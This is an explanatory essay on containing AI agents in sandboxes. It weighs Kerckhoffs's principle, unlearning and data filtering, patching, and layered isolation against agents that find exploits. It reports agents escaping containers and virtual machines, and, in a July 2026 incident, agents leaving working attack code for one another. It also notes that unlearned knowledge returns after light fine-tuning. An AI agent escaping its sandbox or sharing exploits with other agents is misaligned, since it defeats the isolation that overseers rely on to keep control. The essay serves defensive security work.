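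Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. An army has to give its cipher system to many people, and the enemy could capture a copy in any battle. Commanders in the field can't simply agree on a new system when that happens. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could even copy.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon built the same idea into a mathematical theory by assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used" and how likely each key is. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because people should expect an opponent to discover their system.

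Shannon also argued that the assumption gives the opponent less of an advantage than it seems to. An opponent who does not know which of several ciphers is in use can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. Suppose there are three possible ciphers, each with the same number of keys. Hiding the choice of cipher triples the number of possibilities, while adding one random letter to the key multiplies it by 26. Changing the key is also much easier than changing the cipher.

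Kerckhoffs's standard requires a system to stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. In an agent's environment, the system is the kernel, the container software and the network layout, and passwords, access tokens and signing keys serve as the key. An agent that has memorised all the public code in its sandbox should therefore still be unable to escape. SandboxEscapeBench failed this standard when it used Vagrant's default login key, which is public.

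The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. A cipher's designer can put all the secrecy into the key, but an undiscovered flaw in a kernel is a secret that nobody chose and nobody can change until someone finds it. Publishing the code lets more people look for flaws, but they may still miss them. The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found had been in public code for 27 years. Following Kerckhoffs's principle therefore keeps developers from relying on the secrecy of their code, but it does not make a sandbox safe.

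The best argument for secrecy is that it delays attacks. Agents needed many more actions to fix bugs in disguised repositories, and they escaped their containers sooner when they knew which weakness the container had. If a developer deletes each sandbox after an hour, a two-hour delay could be enough to prevent an attack. Secrecy also takes little effort, and it is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a company to build a network that would stay safe if its map leaked but lets the company keep the map secret.

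Kerckhoffs answered a similar argument about weak ciphers. Some officers thought a cipher was good enough if it took the enemy three or four hours to break, because battlefield orders soon lose their importance. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy had broken one message, it could immediately read any other message that used the same key.

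His second point applies to agents too. In the July 2026 incident, agents left notes and working attack code for one another, so most of them didn't have to make the discoveries themselves. Deleting sandboxes preserves the delay only if it also deletes everything the agents have left in shared services. Training a later model on records of the earlier attempts can also remove the delay.

### Programs without source code

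An agent can study a program without its source code if it can read the compiled file, which has to be on the machine that runs the program. Keeping the source code private does make the program harder to follow, because compiled code usually lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose.

Xiao and colleagues' Windows experiment shows that current models can build exploits without access to source code. Mythos Preview built working exploits for some flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The advisories and patches helped it locate each flaw, and an agent that had to search the whole kernel without them would have a much harder job.

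Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview can search closed-source programs without such hints. It first reconstructs plausible source code from the compiled program, then looks for flaws in the reconstruction and checks them against the original. The team reports finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, and it gives few details of these flaws, so it does not show how much harder the work was than with real source code.

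Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wants to know whether AI can examine a system's compiled files and establish every network call the system could ever make, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He treats this as an open research question. It is harder than finding a way to attack the program, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and Chismon's proof would have to cover everything the program can do. Models may therefore get past the secrecy of closed-source code before they can certify that the code is safe.

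Keeping code private probably protects a program better when it runs on another machine and the agent can only send it requests. Agents still found new flaws in Artifactory under roughly these conditions, though how much of its code was secret is disputed. Keeping code private also makes it harder for outside researchers to find and report flaws.

### Removing knowledge from a trained model

A developer can remove knowledge before or after training. Filtering takes documents out of the training data, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already learned the material.

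*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) became a standard test of unlearning. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and 1,987 of them concern cybersecurity. The researchers also proposed an unlearning method called RMU. They collected one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain. For each text *x*, they looked at *h*(*x*), the values that the model calculates at one of its internal layers. In simplified form, training then reduced

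$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\lVert h(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

where *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* and *α* are constants that the researchers choose, and *h*₀(*x*) is what the original model calculated. The first term pushes the model's internal values towards noise when it reads about a dangerous topic. The second keeps them close to the original values for everything else.

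On Zephyr-7B, an open model, RMU reduced accuracy on the cyber questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But it fell considerably more on that test's computer security questions, so RMU had also removed harmless security knowledge. The benchmark also tests only knowledge, and a model that fails the cyber questions might still find a flaw by reading code and running experiments.

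The removed knowledge was also easy to bring back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RMU models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous topics and recovered most of the lost abilities. This suggests that RMU mostly blocked access to the knowledge and left much of it in the weights.

People usually worry that retraining will restore unlearned knowledge in open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. An agent in a sandbox can't normally retrain itself, but its developer often continues to train the model after unlearning. If ten unrelated examples can restore the knowledge, ordinary training might restore it by accident, so the developer would have to repeat the unlearning tests on the version it releases.

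### Filtering before training

Filtering should be harder to reverse because the knowledge was never in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using information related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged documents that might contain such information, and a small language model then read those documents to determine which to remove. Because only the flagged documents needed this second check, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

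The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

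But the filtered models could still understand and apply the information when the researchers put it in the prompt. This seriously limits how well filtering can protect a sandbox, because whatever an agent reads is added to its prompt. An agent that has never learned about a kernel flaw can download the advisory if it has internet access, or study the relevant code if a copy is on the machine.

Removing the knowledge helps less the more often the agent can get the same information elsewhere. Suppose remembering an exploit raises an agent's chance of escape by 5 percentage points when it has no other source. If the agent can find an equally good source in four out of five cases, removing the memory lowers its average chance of escape by only 1 point. In a sealed sandbox with no useful documents, removing it would lower the chance by almost the full 5 points.

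A filter for cyber knowledge would also miss some exploit documents and discard some harmless ones. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, and one in a thousand describes an exploit. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss 10,000 exploit documents and discard about ten million harmless ones. If a famous exploit appeared in 500 documents, about five would remain. Filtering could still be worthwhile, since the models Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data. But more than five could remain if the filter tended to miss the same kind of document.

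The results for biology may not carry over to cybersecurity. Much of the biological knowledge that was filtered out comes from laboratory work, which a language model can't do. An agent with a command line can run a program, see what happens and try again within seconds, so it can rediscover far more of what a filter removes. If Mythos Preview's success with exploits came from general progress, as Anthropic believes, a model that had never seen a published exploit could still become fairly good at writing them. It would probably have to reinvent standard techniques first.

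Researchers could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without descriptions of known container escapes, and running both on SandboxEscapeBench. Running the tests with and without internet access would show how much of the effect a search can undo. It would also help to include weaknesses that neither model had read about. If the model trained without the descriptions did worse on those too, then removing them had reduced its skill as well as its memory of particular exploits.

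### What removal would cost

Programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Administrators use advisories to learn which version to install, and programmers can see both a mistake and its repair in a patch. A coding model that had never read about buffer overflows would probably write more of them and notice fewer in other people's code. RMU's effect on ordinary computer-security questions is a small example of this problem.

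Security teams would lose even more. They already use attack techniques to test their own systems and find flaws before criminals do, as ITPro notes in its account of the NCSC's advice. Models without that knowledge would be less useful to them, while attackers could still use other models. A developer that removed the knowledge from all its models would therefore protect its own sandboxes but make the public software they are built from somewhat less secure.

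A developer could filter out only finished exploits for container software and leave in advisories, patches and general explanations, a change most programmers would hardly notice. But the model might still be able to write exploits from what remains, since Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits mainly from advisories and patches. A developer could also train one model for security work and a filtered one for everything else, though it would have to pay for much of the training twice.

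A developer would lose the least by removing information about its own systems. It can leave its internal code, deployment scripts and records of sandbox attacks out of the training data without making the model worse at public programming tasks, though the model might be less helpful to the developer's own engineers. An agent could still learn about those systems by inspecting them, but it would have to start from the beginning each time.

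### Making the knowledge useless

Once an administrator has properly fixed a flaw in the environment, exploits for that flaw fail whether the agent memorised them, downloaded them or worked them out itself. But a capable agent may find another flaw.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits tested GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. He asked the model to escape from a virtual machine on his own computer and updated the computer's software after each success. He later tried Firecracker, a virtual-machine program that Amazon designed to be small and secure.

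| State of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent kernel fixes missing | A recently disclosed kernel flaw | The host crashed |
| All of the distribution's updates installed | A published flaw and an unlabelled bug, both still in the distribution's software | Escape |
| Virtual-machine software rebuilt from the latest source | Three new flaws and one fix missing from the distribution's kernel | Escape |
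| Firecracker | Kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed | The host crashed, but the agent did not escape |

Trail of Bits counts the first result as an escape, although the exploit crashed the host before it worked. No public exploit existed for that flaw, so the agent wrote its own. In the second stage, one of the two bugs had a public fix but no CVE number, so a model that had memorised the entire CVE catalogue would not have known about it. By the third stage, the agent had to do most of the work itself, over about 12 hours.

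Each round of updates left the agent with less published knowledge it could use, so it had to find out more for itself. Patching is supposed to do this, but it did not stop the agent. The updates were also less complete than they seemed. The researcher used Debian 12, an older version of Linux that receives selected security fixes, and the agent repeatedly found fixes that had not reached Debian 12. Trail of Bits concludes that containing capable agents now requires a distribution that updates quickly.

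This was one researcher's test on one computer. The agent started outside the virtual machine, had internet access and knew its task was to escape. The researcher had also turned off some of the kernel's protections against hardware flaws, though the agent could not exploit this reliably. The test shows that a strong model can sometimes escape an ordinary virtual machine, but it can't show how often.

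The flaws that the agent found but did not use are good evidence that simpler systems and careful settings help. One was in the code that displays the virtual machine's screen, which the agent could not reach because the researcher had switched the display off. Another, in a print server, let the agent overwrite files on the host, but access rules kept it away from the files it needed. Neither defence required anyone to know about the flaw beforehand.

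Removing an unnecessary component works the same way, because it removes the component's undiscovered flaws as well as its known ones. Correct settings matter at least as much, since misconfigurations gave agents their easiest escapes in SandboxEscapeBench. Defences that make flaws harder to exploit, such as randomised memory addresses, greatly reduced the number of successful attacks in ExploitGym.

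### Stronger isolation

One kernel flaw can be enough to escape an ordinary container, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. UK AISI's sandboxing toolkit includes a virtual-machine option for high-risk evaluations.

Large providers that run AI models usually use stronger isolation than a plain container, according to Marchand and colleagues. Some use small virtual machines such as Firecracker's, which have very few simulated devices for an attacker to exploit. Others use a program such as gVisor, which itself handles most of a container's requests to the operating system, so fewer reach the host's kernel. Much open-source agent software still relies on ordinary containers because they are fast and work with many other tools.

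These designs follow Kerckhoffs's principle fairly closely. Firecracker and gVisor are open source, and a model can learn a lot about them from training. Their protection comes from limiting what the agent can reach. The failed escape from Firecracker is encouraging, but Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time.

The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after the summer's incidents. It warns that agents may find weak settings or flaws in the controls around them and escape, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. It therefore recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each layer is set up correctly, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The advice grades isolation from lowest, where an agent runs alongside other programs with nothing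 between them, to highest, where it has its own hardware.

Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting through each of two layers. If those chances are independent, it gets through both 1% of the time. If both layers contain the same flawed component, one exploit may defeat both, and the chance could be close to 10%. Two containers on the same kernel would therefore protect much less than a container inside a virtual machine.

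The NCSC has a similar four-level scale for networks, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to block connections by default and allow only those the agent needs. Blocking connections limits what the agent can look up as well as its ways of escaping. An agent without internet access can't download an exploit for a flaw it only partly remembers, so what it has memorised matters more.

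Every permitted connection becomes part of the boundary, as the package service Artifactory did for OpenAI's sandboxes. For particularly risky work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information already in it. That would have removed Artifactory as a way out, but developers would have had to predict what software their agents would need.

Limiting credentials reduces the damage an agent can do if it escapes. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions it needs and credentials that expire quickly. A proxy can also add a credential to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent never sees it. These measures put Kerckhoffs's third requirement into practice, because an operator can replace a short-lived token in minutes. A token that an agent finds in another agent's notes may already have expired.
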